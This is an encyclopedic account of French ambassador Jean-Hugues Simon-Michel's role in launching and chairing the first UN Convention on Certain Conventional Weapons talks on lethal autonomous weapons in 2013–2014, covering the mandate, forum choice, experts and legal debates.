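# Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel and the start of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

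## The diplomat, the treaty and the new question

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel is a French diplomat who chaired the first talks that governments held specifically on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Diplomats use that term for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though governments did not agree on a definition in 2013 or 2014. Simon-Michel was then France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In November 2013 he got the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, to agree to hold the talks. He ran them in May 2014 as an informal meeting of experts, which could discuss the subject but not negotiate. Any one of those states could have blocked the talks by objecting, so his success depended heavily on how much he asked for.

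The Conference on Disarmament is a standing forum of 65 states that has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Simon-Michel represented France there in 2013, the year the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international sales of conventional arms. He discussed that treaty with the journalist Matthieu Mabin in Theatrum Belli's *Entretien avec Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel*. He still held the post in November 2014, when the United Nations' *List of participants* (2014) for that month's CCW meeting lists him as head of a French team of eight, including a naval captain, a lieutenant-colonel from the general staff and an official from the defence ministry's legal department. Alice Guitton took up the Geneva disarmament post on 17 August 2015, according to the French foreign ministry's list of serving ambassadors (Ministère de l’Europe et des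 affaires étrangères, 2018).

The ministry later made him its ethics officer, whom staff can consult about their professional obligations. The *Décision du 30 août 2023 portant nomination du référent déontologue* (2023) appointed him from 1 September 2023. The *Décision du 1er juillet 2026 portant nomination du référent déontologue* (2026) renewed the appointment at his request from 1 September 2026.

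### How the CCW works

The CCW and the Conference on Disarmament are separate bodies, but the same people often serve in both. In November 2014, France, Brazil, Germany, India, Italy and Japan all sent their Conference on Disarmament ambassadors to lead their CCW delegations. The CCW's design determines what those ambassadors can do under it.

The convention deals with weapons that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, yet its main text bans none of them. It is a framework that sets out who can join, how members amend the treaty and how they add to it. The actual prohibitions sit in protocols, and by 2013 there were five:

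- Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II restricts mines and booby-traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans blinding lasers.
- Protocol V deals with the unexploded munitions that a war leaves behind.

A government that joins the treaty must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. The treaty does not provide for inspectors.

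The member states, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, meet every year, usually in November, and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no state present objects. A government with doubts can stay silent, and much of a chair's work is finding wording that doubters will not object to.

The main argument for consensus is that it brings in governments that would probably stay away from a body that could outvote them. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia all sent delegations in November 2014, and Russia's included seven officials from its defence and industry ministries. Any rule on new weapons would have little effect unless it bound governments like these.

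Because the CCW works by consensus, a single reluctant government can hold up an agreement. In 1996 the CCW states tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada and others negotiated a full ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A group led by Norway concluded a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, also outside the CCW, and the CCW's own attempt at a weaker protocol failed in November 2011. In March 2013, only months before Simon-Michel's proposal, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that also worked by consensus. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and won by 154 votes to 3.

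Under the CCW, states can take up a subject at different levels of commitment:

- At an informal meeting of experts, governments listen to specialists and exchange views. They adopt no conclusions. The chair may write a report, but does so on the chair's own responsibility, and no government has to approve it.
- A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a formal body. In spite of the name, every High Contracting Party can take part. It adopts its report by consensus and can recommend further steps, including a new treaty.
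- In a negotiation, governments bargain over the text of a protocol that they may later have to obey.

The labels overlap somewhat, since the CCW states negotiated Protocol V inside a GGE. Whether a meeting can negotiate depends on its mandate, the agreed text that sets what it may discuss, for how long, and what it must produce. Moving from discussion to negotiation requires a new mandate, and so a new consensus. Mandates also tend to be short, often a single year, so an unwilling government has regular chances to stop the work without having to argue against the subject.

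### The precedent of blinding lasers

Protocol IV was an encouraging precedent for anyone who wanted the CCW to deal with a weapon that armies did not yet have. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of anti-personnel lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on the subject from 1989 to 1991. The CCW states adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995, before any army had used such weapons in war. It took effect in July 1998.

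The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States may not use such lasers or transfer them to anyone, but the protocol does not prohibit building or owning them. It also does not cover the lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide munitions, or blindness that occurs as a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against an enemy's optical equipment.

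That narrowness probably explains a lot of the success. France had requested the Vienna conference mainly because of landmines, but under the same consensus rule the delegates agreed on lasers and deadlocked on mines. Mines were in arsenals everywhere, while blinding lasers were in very few. Still, a Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for sale, and the Pentagon had renounced them only weeks earlier. So Protocol IV is good evidence that the CCW can act before a weapon spreads, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when major armies expect to need the weapon.

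### From campaign to diplomatic question

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a New York advocacy group, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons". Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior-level review for some systems, but it did not rule out fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to seek a ban.

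Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) came out the same month. Heyns, a South African law professor, advised the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killing as an independent expert. He used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" where the CCW talks would later use LAWS, but the definition was much the same. The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both accepted it, as he pointed out, but they disagreed about what to do.

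Heyns explained autonomy by the role the human plays. With a remotely piloted drone, a person "in the loop" decides on the use of force. A person "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. With full autonomy, people are "out of the loop", although they still set the machine's goals and decide when to activate it. Heyns had little confidence in "on the loop" supervision and counted weapons under it as autonomous in practice, because a machine may decide in nanoseconds, on information its supervisor cannot see. He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured, predictable setting, whereas an autonomous system has to cope with an open one, so its behaviour may be impossible to predict, especially when it encounters other autonomous systems. He stressed that autonomy in this sense does not require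 free will or consciousness.

By his account no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but several systems came close:

- The American Phalanx gun detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft for the ship that carries it.
- Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar emitters on a fire-and-forget basis.
- Samsung Techwin's guard robots in the Korean demilitarised zone had human operators, but also an "automatic mode".
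- Britain's Taranis, a prototype combat drone, could search for and locate an enemy but needed permission to attack.

The Harpy seems to fit the definition, unless it is excluded because it targets radars and not people. A government that owned such systems had an obvious reason to care how the term was defined. The comparison with lasers is also weaker here, because a blinding laser is one device with one purpose, while autonomy, as Heyns described it, arrives in small increments, on platforms that also have civilian uses, and combines several technologies that each serve other purposes. He conceded that clear dividing lines would be difficult to find.

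### Could a machine obey the law of war?

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and fighters. Proportionality requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians.

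Heyns doubted that machines could reliably apply these rules, but he considered the opposing arguments fairly. A robot would struggle to recognise that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In an insurgency, fighters can often be identified only by their conduct, and interpreting conduct requires judging intentions. Proportionality is harder still, because the value of a target changes from moment to moment and it is unclear how to program the standard lawyers apply, which is what a "reasonable military commander" would do.

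Soldiers, on the other hand, can shoot out of fear. A robot has no survival instinct, so it could move closer to an unidentified person and fire only if that person fired first. It does not act from revenge or panic, and it can keep a digital record of its actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a military robot within the law. Some lawyers thought that if such machines complied with the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

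He answered that it depends on the case. A weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might meet the legal standard, but one that has to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal might not. This answer could lead to permitting some uses and prohibiting others, whereas the campaigners wanted a ban on the weapons.

Two of his other concerns do not depend on how well a robot aims. The first is that a government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. The second is that a machine should not hold the power of life and death over a human being. Better targeting software will not change the minds of people who accept that principle, and those who reject it will see a ban as a possible cause of avoidable deaths. Expert discussion can narrow the factual dispute about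 targeting, but not the moral dispute.

Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria on activities from testing and production to deployment and use, until they had agreed on an international framework. He also called for a high-level panel to work out an international policy. His reasons were mostly about timing. Little is known about a weapon's risks before it exists, but by the time it does, the people with a stake in it may be too powerful for effective control. Governments able to build these machines said that they did not currently envisage using them, but this did not reassure him, because armies had first used both aeroplanes and drones for surveillance only. His predecessor had already suggested an expert group in 2010.

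Governments that saw no need for a new treaty could point to Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result, so the quality of the review depends on the government. Supporters of a ban looked more to the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and also appears in the CCW's preamble. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether those words can by themselves make a weapon unlawful or only guide the reading of other rules.

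A British group that took its name from Article 36 offered another approach in April 2013. It asked governments to commit to "meaningful human control" over each attack, meaning that a person must have real control over it and not merely start the machine. The phrase moved attention from the robot to the person, and a government could support it without first deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", it did not specify how much human involvement is enough.

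## Getting states to agree to talks in 2013

Governments first debated these weapons together on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Each delegation had up to three minutes, and about two dozen spoke on the subject, according to *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and her report includes transcripts of the speeches. Pakistan called for a ban and cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium that Heyns wanted. Britain opposed a ban because it considered existing law sufficient, and it was the only government to do so openly. No government opposed further discussion, but governments disagreed about where to hold it.

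Another French diplomat, Katerina Doychinov, delivered France's statement to the Council. She said that France neither had nor intended to acquire robots that could fire independently, and that people had to keep their role in the decision to open fire. She proposed the CCW as the forum because it could bring together legal, technical and military expertise, along with the countries needed to make any new rules universal. She also questioned the need for the expert panel that Heyns wanted the UN's human rights commissioner to convene. France had therefore chosen its forum more than five months before the CCW took its decision.

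Brazil was the only other government to name the CCW that day, and it also wanted the Council to keep working on the subject. The United States asked for a forum that centred on international humanitarian law and included states that had such systems or were considering them. The European Union preferred the UN's arms control bodies. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, also lists Pakistan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States among the governments that called for the CCW in May, but her own transcripts do not support this. All four named it in October.

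By then the discussion had moved to the First Committee in New York, where the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament. On 8 October France described the role of people in decisions to use lethal force as a fundamental question whose terms needed clarifying. It wanted to do this in "an appropriate disarmament forum" that combined the necessary expertise with "all the States concerned". Wareham attributes the proposal to Simon-Michel. On 30 October he repeated most of the passage and added, as chair of the coming CCW meeting, that the CCW met those criteria. Both extracts appear in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). The second speech was also a French statement, but he used it to promote a plan he would soon present as a neutral chair.

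*Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that between the two speeches, the French delegation told a campaign event on 21 October that it had been consulting other states about a mandate and would propose one in November. The consultations had apparently won some support. The Netherlands said it supported "the proposal of the CCW chair for an informal discussion". The United States backed "an informal, exploratory discussion", provided the mandate was right, and was already working on the wording with other members. By the end of October, sixteen governments had raised the subject in the committee, nine for the first time.

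UNA-UK's *UN discussions on killer robots gather pace* (2013) reproduces a press notice of 7 November that described France as having already tabled a mandate. Simon-Michel put his draft to governments at informal consultations in Geneva on Monday 11 November. Gandenberger's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013), written for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the draft provided for a three-day informal meeting of experts. The annual meeting opened on Thursday 14 November with Simon-Michel in the chair. On Friday 15 November, the states adopted a report containing the mandate, which now provided for a four-day meeting of experts.

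### The mandate, clause by clause

Under the final text, the chair was to convene the experts from 13 to 16 May 2014 to discuss the issues raised by "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". India had the discussion limited to "the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The chair would then report to the annual meeting in November 2014 "under his own responsibility".

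The draft mandate used the verb "discuss", which allowed only an exchange of views. India's disarmament ambassador said in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (Varma, 2013) that a "discussion mandate" would permit a frank exchange "without prejudice to any viewpoint". A government could therefore attend without conceding that these weapons needed new rules, or even that they were a problem. The disadvantage for supporters of a ban was that the members would need a fresh consensus in November 2014 to continue the talks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of roboticists, lawyers and other specialists that belonged to the campaign, welcomed the draft but suggested a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which it thought would show that states took the matter seriously. Such a group could have made recommendations, although any state could have blocked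 them. ICRAC also asked for five days of talks.

The sharpest disagreement that Gandenberger reports was over the words "emerging technologies" in the mandate. Cuba wanted to delete them, and Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested covering "existing" technologies as well, which also failed. The United States had a fairly clear interest in keeping the words. In May the US delegate had told the Human Rights Council that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, could operate in an autonomous mode under human supervision and met the basic definition in Heyns's report. A mandate about emerging technologies made it less likely that the talks would focus on weapons that armies already relied on.

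The phrase could keep the best available evidence out of the talks. ICRAC warned that it might discourage governments from considering existing "precursor" systems that already raised humanitarian questions. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had argued in October that discussing such systems would help define how much human control is adequate. Delegations could still cite a Patriot battery as an example, but the wording gave a reluctant delegation grounds to call the example irrelevant.

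The word "lethal" matched the term Heyns had used and kept attention on France's question of whether a machine should decide to kill. ICRAC thought it too narrow, because autonomous systems with "less-than-lethal" weapons could still cause unnecessary suffering, and systems that attacked only equipment could be destabilising, particularly if they reacted to one another in unexpected ways. The second objection seems stronger, since two automated defences could start an exchange of fire without either having a human target, a danger that is marginal to the subject if "lethal" is read literally.

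India asked for the clause "objectives and purposes of the Convention" and got it. Varma's statement suggests why India might have valued it. He described the CCW as balancing humanitarian concerns with the military necessity of weapons, so a delegation could cite the clause to insist that military usefulness belonged in the discussion. The clause also tied the talks to a treaty about armed conflict, which left police use of autonomous weapons outside their natural scope.

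The chair would report "under his own responsibility", and Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) noted that the participants would not have to approve the report. States therefore could not weaken it on the last day of the meeting, but they also did not have to endorse any of it. The mandate also required the report to reflect the discussions "objectively", which limited how far the chair could push his own conclusions.

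### Why no state blocked it

An open objection to the text was hard to justify because it provided only for four days of talks and a non-binding report, and the arrangement would lapse unless the members renewed it. During the week of the meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Seize the opportunity for action* noted that no state had announced an objection, but that the outcome was still uncertain because the decision required consensus.

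A mandate to negotiate a ban would almost certainly have failed, leaving Simon-Michel with no meeting to chair in May. Britain had already ruled out supporting a ban, and the United States supported an exploratory discussion. Even the more modest mandate drew complaints from China, Russia and Belarus, which wanted different dates and did not get them. Gandenberger nonetheless counts China, Belarus and Cuba among the governments that supported holding the meeting, so China's requests look more like bargaining over the terms than reluctance to talk.

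Refusing talks would also have been risky for the military powers. Britain and the United States had argued in May that the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for this subject. If the CCW had then rejected it too, supporters of a ban could have returned to the Council or started a separate process, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. No single state would have had a veto in either case. That probably made a modest discussion in the CCW more attractive to governments that wanted no treaty.

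### The argument over the forum

The best argument for the CCW was its membership. It had 117 parties in November 2013, including the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain, all of which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) described as advanced in developing autonomous weapons. Greece told the First Committee that a body containing the main producers and users could balance military utility against humanitarian concerns. Japan and the United States pointed to the military and legal experts who attended CCW meetings. The CCW also suited campaigners, who could take part in its meetings and cite its ban on blinding lasers.

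The CCW's recent record was less encouraging. In November, India said it was disappointed that the CCW had failed to adopt a protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) complained that it had spent several years asking for a mandate to discuss incendiary weapons and possible changes to Protocol III.

The human rights argument was partly about the use of these machines outside armed conflict. Heyns told the Council that repressive governments could use them against domestic opponents, in policing situations where only human rights law applies. In the debate that followed, Russia asked about uses outside combat, and Sierra Leone asked whether killing a terrorism suspect by robot, away from any battlefield and without a trial, would be an extrajudicial execution (UN Geneva, 2013). A protocol written for armed conflict might not cover any of these uses.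 The Council also decides by majority vote, so a few unwilling governments cannot keep a subject off its agenda. But it has much less military expertise, and a resolution passed over the objections of the states building the weapons might not change what they build.

Heyns asked for both the disarmament and the human rights bodies to take part, and in October he told an audience in New York that no single forum could deal with the whole subject. Austria and Brazil stressed that talks in the CCW should not stop other UN bodies from acting, and Article 36 and Human Rights Watch agreed. The mandate agreed in November did not reserve the subject for the CCW. France got the forum it wanted without any other government having to give up the option of using the Human Rights Council, which presumably made the proposal easier to accept. The CCW was the better place to start on battlefield weapons,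 because the states most likely to build them already took part in it, but it was much less useful for addressing concerns about policing.

### How people received the mandate

The campaign called the decision "historic", and Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* described it as a landmark move. The enthusiasm was partly about speed, as the decision came only seven months after the campaign's launch. By then, 44 governments had spoken publicly on the subject. Arms Control Today reported that Wareham found the lack of opposition noteworthy. "Nobody's calling for the status quo," she told the magazine.

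The campaigners urged governments to go beyond discussion by returning in November 2014 and agreeing to negotiate a treaty banning the weapons, perhaps as a sixth protocol to the CCW. The day before states adopted the mandate, Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, told delegates that people at the UN in Geneva liked the phrase "step-by-step", and asked the delegates to treat the mandate as "the first step on to a ladder".

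In an email to Arms Control Today on 25 November, Simon-Michel also described the May meeting as "a first step toward building a common understanding of the questions raised". He wrote that the subject was complex, partly because the technologies were still under development, and that it was "too early to say" what the final result of the process would be. He expected the discussions and his report to enable the members to take "an informed decision" in November 2014 on how to go further. This careful answer fitted the mandate. Endorsing a ban or ruling one out would have given some delegations reason to distrust him as chair before the meeting began.

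### How much was Simon-Michel's own work?

There is stronger evidence that France initiated the talks than that Simon-Michel personally brokered them. France proposed the CCW in May through another diplomat, and in October the French delegation described consulting other states. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay on the Geneva debates, likewise attributes the first meeting to the "initiative of France". In its statement of 14 November, the Australian Mission in Geneva (2013) praised "France's work" without singling out the ambassador.

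The campaign thanked Simon-Michel by name for his work to secure the mandate, and Human Rights Watch praised his "leadership and vision". Speakers at UN meetings routinely compliment the chair, so such remarks alone are weak evidence of his role. Two of the tributes are more specific. Wareham thanked him and his team for intense work during the week and "over the preceding months", and Varma thanked him for organising informal consultations and seminars where delegations could learn about the subject before the meeting. Chairs ordinarily consult on drafts, but arranging seminars on an unfamiliar technology takes more initiative, and it probably helped with governments that had no policy yet.

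The changes to his draft are also consistent with skilful brokering. The final version added a day and India's phrase, which required little concession from the other delegations. It left out the Cuban and Chinese amendments, which would have reopened the dispute with Israel and the United States. But the Americans had been working on the wording since October, and neither the tributes nor Gandenberger's account identifies a government whose mind Simon-Michel changed.

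## Running the first meeting in May 2014

The experts' meeting opened at the UN in Geneva on Tuesday 13 May 2014, probably with 87 states taking part. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* gives that total, but its breakdown of 71 parties and signatories and 12 observers adds up to only 83. Simon-Michel added four states to the list of participants on the last afternoon, which would account for the difference. Wareham gives 87 in one place and 86 in another, without explaining why. The UN staff who support the CCW called the turnout a record for a meeting of this kind.

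Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, gave the opening address. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Møller (2014) described the meeting as only a first step but urged delegates to "take bold action". He told them that international law too often responds only after people have suffered, and that they had a chance to act beforehand. He called the ban on blinding lasers "an example to be followed again".

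Simon-Michel said he wanted delegates to become better acquainted with the subject. He told the news agency AFP that these were "dual technologies" with many legitimate civilian uses. "This must not be about restricting research in this field," he added, as quoted by Fowler (2014), in *UN talks take aim at 'killer robots'*. In his closing remarks on Friday, he also cited the laser ban, but only to argue that early talks were normal, since the CCW had previously discussed weapons not yet in use. Møller used the same precedent to argue for acting early. A government that opposed a ban could still accept Simon-Michel's argument, which made it safer for a chair whose mandate was only to discuss. The Czech delegation rejected even the comparison, saying that LAWS were nothing like blinding lasers.

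### The agenda and its speakers

The provisional agenda of the CCW (2014) set aside Tuesday morning for general statements and Friday for conclusions. In between, outside experts opened each session, and governments then responded. Simon-Michel asked four other ambassadors to lead sessions as friends of the chair and led the military session himself.

| Session | Led by | Planned time | Opening speakers |
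|---|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | Michael Biontino, Germany | 4½ hours | Raja Chatila, Paul Scharre, Ronald Arkin, Noel Sharkey, Jean-Paul Laumond, Hajime Wakuda, Youngwoon Park |
| Ethics and sociology | Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, Brazil | 1½ hours | Dominique Lambert, Peter Asaro |
| International humanitarian law | Aya Thiam Diallo, Mali | 3 hours | Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman, Marco Sassòli |
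| Other international law | Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone | 3 hours | Thilo Marauhn, Christof Heyns, Nils Melzer |
| Operational and military aspects | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 3 hours | Mark Hagerott, Heigo Sato, Olivier Madiot, Wolfgang Richter |

The agenda also listed questions for each session, some of which assumed a good deal. "What are the differences between autonomy and automaticity?" presupposed that engineers could state a difference. By Friday Biontino had to report that the experts had no generally accepted definition of an autonomous system and no agreed line between "autonomous" and "automated". The first legal session was to consider how LAWS might affect distinction, proportionality and precaution, which meant judging the weapons by existing law. None of the legal questions was about whether states needed new law. The military session began from "What are the advantages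 and disadvantages of the use of LAWS?", which treated the choice as one of weighing benefits against drawbacks.

The schedule gave ethics a quarter of the time it gave law, though the ethics discussion ran on after lunch. One question for the session was "Are LAWS socially acceptable?", and delegates noted that the answer might change. Canada suggested that people's revulsion could fade as they got used to civilian robots. Germany agreed that societies come to accept things they once rejected, but it did not want German society to get used to machines deciding over life and death before thinking through the ethics. Human control became the most discussed idea of the week, although it was not among the agenda's questions.

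All the invited speakers were men. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* counts 17 experts in 18 slots, which matches the provisional agenda, which lists Melzer twice. Wareham and Vice's *None of the UN Experts Debating Killer Robots Are Women* counts 18 experts. The extra man is presumably Park, a South Korean defence research official, who is missing from the agenda but appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014). Women led both legal sessions, and several spoke from the floor.

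Norway and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, complained about this on the first day. The organisers told campaigners that governments had proposed the experts and had not put forward any suitable women. Sharkey (2014) responded in *ICRAC’s world leading female experts* by naming six women from his own organisation. The organisers' account may well be accurate, but it does not explain why they did not ask for more names. Heyns, the only invited speaker who worked in the Global South, called for more people from there and for more women. Wareham told Vice that she was "not sure we can read too much into it". Article 36 began collecting pledges from men not to speak on all-male panels.

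### France's position and the chair's two roles

France considered it too early to write a definition, but it described the autonomous weapons it had in mind. They would operate without human supervision, adapt to a changing environment and act in ways that people could not fully predict, using artificial intelligence that learned for itself. France excluded existing automated weapons and remotely controlled ones.

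France also opposed a moratorium, arguing that it would hamper civilian research, according to *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter by Boulanin and Grip in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Boulanin and Grip present this as a response to Austria's call for a freeze on development programmes. But the French statement they cite dates from 13 May and Austria's from 16 May, so France was more likely answering earlier proposals such as Heyns's. In the military session, France repeated that the decision should stay with people and said that a fully autonomous lethal system would conflict with permanent human control, but it still thought a definitive position premature.

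Boulanin and Grip attribute the French statement on technical issues to Simon-Michel. Wareham attributes it only to France, and a list kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2014), includes a French-language "Statement by France" without naming a speaker. Simon-Michel could have delivered the statement, because Biontino was leading the technical session, but his name may have been on the text because he headed the delegation. Either way, it was a national statement, not a ruling from the chair. A colleague presumably spoke for France in the military session, since Simon-Michel was chairing it.

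A CCW chair is normally a serving ambassador, so some overlap between the two roles is unavoidable, but here it was considerable. Simon-Michel's remark to AFP about research was essentially the argument France made against a moratorium the same day. Three of the 18 experts also worked for French institutions: Chatila and Laumond for the national research centre, and Madiot for the armed forces.

Decent evidence also suggests that he did not arrange the meeting to favour France's views. Sierra Leone had supported a moratorium and Brazil wanted the Human Rights Council to stay involved, and he gave a session to each. Sharkey and Asaro, both from ICRAC, were on the programme, as was Heyns. Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, thanked the French ambassador for an "excellent meeting", although such thanks are customary. Britain, Russia and the United States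 shared France's support for excluding existing weapons, so Simon-Michel hardly needed the chair's powers to promote this.

### Could machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, had been arguing about military robots for years before their formal debate at the technical session. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that a properly developed machine could be faster and smarter than a soldier and could save civilian lives by behaving more ethically.

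Sharkey replied that decades of research had not produced a reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from fighters. He thought machines would also be unable to judge proportionality for the foreseeable future, and he warned that computer systems are unreliable and open to outside interference.

Arkin and Sharkey agreed on more than the billing suggested. Arkin opposed a ban as premature, but he did not want anyone to deploy these weapons unless they could comply with international humanitarian law. He even supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. The two disagreed more about what would happen once the weapons existed. By Sharkey's account, Arkin imagined a single country using them in limited circumstances. Sharkey expected mass proliferation, with rival machines interacting unpredictably. If a robot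 did better than soldiers in a test, that would resolve Sharkey's doubts about targeting, but it would be little help in predicting what would happen once dozens of armies had such robots.

The next day, Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, proposed a standard for such a test. He said a machine should recognise a wounded fighter as well as a human being could, not as well as God could. Jeangène Vilmer quotes the remark approvingly in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016). He belonged to the French delegation in 2014 but wrote the article in his own name.

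The benchmark seems right to the extent that armies do not demand perfection from soldiers either, but it is hard to show that a machine meets it. Sharkey argued that no one could determine how an autonomous weapon would behave in unanticipated circumstances against an enemy who adapts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked how anyone could test a weapon adequately without being able to predict its effects. Sassòli himself considered predictability imperative, and France asked him what the word meant and how predictable these weapons would be. If the machines were as unpredictable as France's description implied, good test results would be weak evidence of how they would behave in a war.

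The delegates were silent for a while after the debate. Then Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. The US delegation took Arkin's argument more seriously, and asked in the ethics session how reducing civilian deaths would change the moral calculation. In the same session, Asaro argued that a machine cannot consider the value of the life it takes.

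### Does existing law suffice?

The three speakers on the first legal panel agreed that LAWS are not inherently illegal. Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued that any weapon can be used unlawfully and that existing law was adequate to regulate LAWS. Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. He thought a ban could also do moral harm if autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than people. Sassòli conceded that computers could not yet distinguish civilians from combatants, but he assumed that one day they would. He added that machines would not commit crimes such as rape.

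Pakistan found it "highly debatable" to apply the same principles to "a killing machine" as to a weapon in human hands. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the meeting that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. She thought the weapons' inability to comply with existing law was a major problem and that new law was the best solution. Heather Roff of ICRAC replied to Sassòli's point about rape by noting that rape is often state policy. In those cases a soldier's emotions are not the main cause, so removing them would not solve the problem.

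The central question is whether an autonomous weapon is still a tool that people can use lawfully. Israel thought it could be if people restricted it to a particular territory, set of targets or task, and wanted states to assess each system separately. Britain could imagine lawful use with a high level of human oversight where no civilians were present. On this view, a general ban would go too far.

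India doubted that the existing duty to review new weapons would be enough, because governments had agreed on it when people were central to the use of force. Pakistan objected that each state carries out these reviews alone. Belarus took the panel's reasoning further, arguing that if the existence of the law were enough, states could disband the Conference on Disarmament and simply obey the law.

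Docherty's complaint about the panel was fair. None of its three members argued for a new treaty, the campaign's central demand. Heyns provided some balance on the next morning's panel, calling LAWS the "exact kind of situation that the Martens Clause is designed to address". But he had been invited to speak on human rights law, and Melzer was on that panel too. Roff wrote in HuffPost that many of the experts who cited benefits had links to the powerful states that favoured the weapons. If governments proposed the names, as the organisers said, it was fairly predictable that the selection would favour governments with many military specialists, even if Simon-Michel did not intend it.

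### Existing weapons or future ones

The ICRC suggested studying what it called "critical functions", meaning acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, instead of searching for a line between automated and autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) explains that the organization had used this approach at its own meeting in March, with 21 states and 13 independent experts.

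Governments would examine how people control weapons that already perform these functions. These weapons tended to have narrow tasks, limited types of target and restricted settings. Governments could then ask which combinations of autonomy and human control were acceptable, and in what circumstances. The ICRC also suggested that they share their legal reviews of such weapons. They could do all of this without first defining autonomy.

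The ICRC's approach would bring existing weapons into the discussion, including missile-defence guns like the Phalanx, which France's description would exclude. Britain said it understood that the talks did not concern existing systems, and the United States said that delegates were there to discuss future technology. Waxman warned that a requirement of meaningful human control could cast doubt on many existing systems. Jeangène Vilmer later gave other reasons for caution, arguing that governments were unlikely to share precise information about their missile defences and that the subject could draw the CCW into strategic questions beyond its remit.

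By Thursday the ICRC was asking whether the meeting's focus on science fiction risked missing the point, and it recommended focusing on "science fact" instead. Article 36 raised a related concern that only a few countries might ever have the most advanced machines, whereas control over weapons matters to every country. The US delegation also wanted less science fiction, and its head, Stephen Townley, complained about images from popular culture. But he wanted delegates to consider where the technology was likely to go, while the ICRC wanted them to start with weapons they could inspect.

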